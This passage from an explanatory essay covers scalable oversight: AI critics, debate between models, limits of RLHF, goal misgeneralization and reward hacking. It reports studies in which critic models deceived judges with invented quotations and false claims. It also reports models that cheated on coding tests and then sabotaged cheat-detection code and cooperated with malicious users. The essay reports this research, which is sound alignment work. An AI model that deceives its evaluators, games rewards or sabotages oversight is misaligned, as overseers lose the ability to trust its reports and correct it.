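Another approach keeps human judges but gives them help. A second model can point out possible flaws, which are easier for people to check than to find. In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (2024), OpenAI trained a model to criticise code. People who worked with it found about as many bugs as the model did alone, and reported fewer that didn't exist.

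In debate, two models argue in front of the judge, and each earns reward for winning. Researchers hope that a false claim is harder to defend than to expose. Kenton and colleagues report that in earlier tests, short debates between people did not significantly help human judges in 2022, and later debates helped when the debaters were skilled people but not when they were GPT-4. *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* reports a more encouraging result from 2024. Human judges answering questions about a passage they couldn't read got 88% right with the help of a debate between models, compared with 60% without it.

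These experiments tested whether debate helps judges, while Kenton and colleagues tested whether it makes a better reward. One model acted as both solver and critic, writing a solution and a critique of at most 150 words. The judge read both and voted eight times on whether the answer was correct. If six votes favoured the solver, for example, the solver got a reward of 0.75 and the critic 0.25.

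With a critic, the judge's verdicts stayed reliable for much longer. Accuracy reached 74.7%, closing about 45% of the gap between the AI judge and the answer checker, and then held steady. This stability matters more than the two extra points because developers without an answer key can't tell when to stop training.

Some critics argued dishonestly. Without a word limit, they won nearly every debate by writing at length. With a weaker judge, they invented quotations and falsely claimed that the solver had misread the question. Letting the solver reply brought accuracy with the weaker judge almost up to the level reached with the standard judge. In a separate experiment, the researchers rewarded critics for convincing the judge of the truth, whether the solution was right or wrong, but the critics learned to do this only slowly. Another team, whose work Kenton and colleagues discuss, also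 saw solvers become more accurate while critics learned to deceive the judge.

The judge in these training runs was a model, so they don't show how well a person would judge. In mathematics, an honest critic can also point to something definite, whereas on a question of taste or policy, a judge may find it much harder to tell a sound objection from a merely clever one.

### Is it a general way to align models?

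The case for the method is that developers don't need a formula for the goal, only a person or system that can say which of two outputs is better. Such comparisons were enough to train models to produce backflips, summaries, songs and molecules. AI judges, rubrics and debate extend the method to more tasks because they replace or support the human judge without changing the rest of the training loop.

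In *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023), Casper, Davies and colleagues accept that RLHF is useful but doubt that it can be sufficient. They separate problems that better engineering could solve from those that would remain in any version of RLHF. The second group includes the problems that people cannot evaluate difficult work, that they are easily misled, and that one reward has to represent a divided society. Reward models can also generalise wrongly from correct labels.

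Part of the reply is that a fundamental problem can still be reduced. In the debate experiment, a weak judge could supervise a stronger model for longer than it could alone. Judges don't have to be perfect either, since training on very noisy votes still helped the music generator. Casper and colleagues recommend combining RLHF with other safeguards, so that its failures don't go unnoticed, rather than abandoning it. The disagreement is largely over whether assistance for judges can improve as fast as the models they judge.

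Even if every reward were correct, the rewards would not determine which goal a generator learns, because training rewards outputs and many different goals can lead to the same outputs. Suppose one generator aims to give the true answer and another aims to give the answer its judge will approve. Whenever the judge is right, both produce the same output, so the reward does not favour one over the other. They behave differently only when the judge is wrong or absent.

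Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2022) showed this with a video game in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*. During training, the agent earned its reward by reaching a coin, which was always at the end of the level. When the researchers moved the coin, the agent often ran past it to the end. The reward had been correct throughout training, but heading for the coin and heading for the end of the level had earned the same reward.

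Varied training is the obvious remedy, and the agent did better when some training levels put the coin elsewhere. This works if developers know which two goals they need to tell apart. The intended goal may be easier for language models to learn, because they start with a lot of knowledge about what people mean, unlike an agent that learns a game from nothing. But a model could know what people want and still not pursue it.

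Anthropic's *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (2025) gives more direct evidence about language models. The researchers taught a model about ways to cheat on programming tests, then trained it on real coding tasks where the cheats worked. Once the model had learned to cheat, it also behaved badly in situations unrelated to the tests, such as by cooperating with malicious users and trying to sabotage code intended to detect cheating. RLHF on ordinary conversations then made it behave well in conversations, but some of the bad behaviour remained when it worked as an agent. Good behaviour on the kind of output people had ranked was therefore poor evidence that the model would behave well on other kinds.

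This was a deliberately unfavourable test, since the researchers supplied the cheats and chose tasks that were vulnerable to them. As one remedy, they told the model during training that cheating was acceptable in this setting. It still cheated, but most of the wider misbehaviour disappeared. The same rewarded outputs led to different behaviour elsewhere, depending on the accompanying instructions. This supports the claim that rewards alone don't determine a model's goals, and gives developers another way to influence what the model learns.

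Evidence from the debate experiments is more favourable to rewards. Kenton and colleagues instructed some solvers to give wrong answers. With training, these solvers eventually ignored the instruction and became about as accurate as solvers that never received it. This happened with and without a critic, although accuracy lasted longer with one. However, an instruction in a prompt is much easier to override than a goal that a model has already learned, and the researchers left testing learned goals for later.
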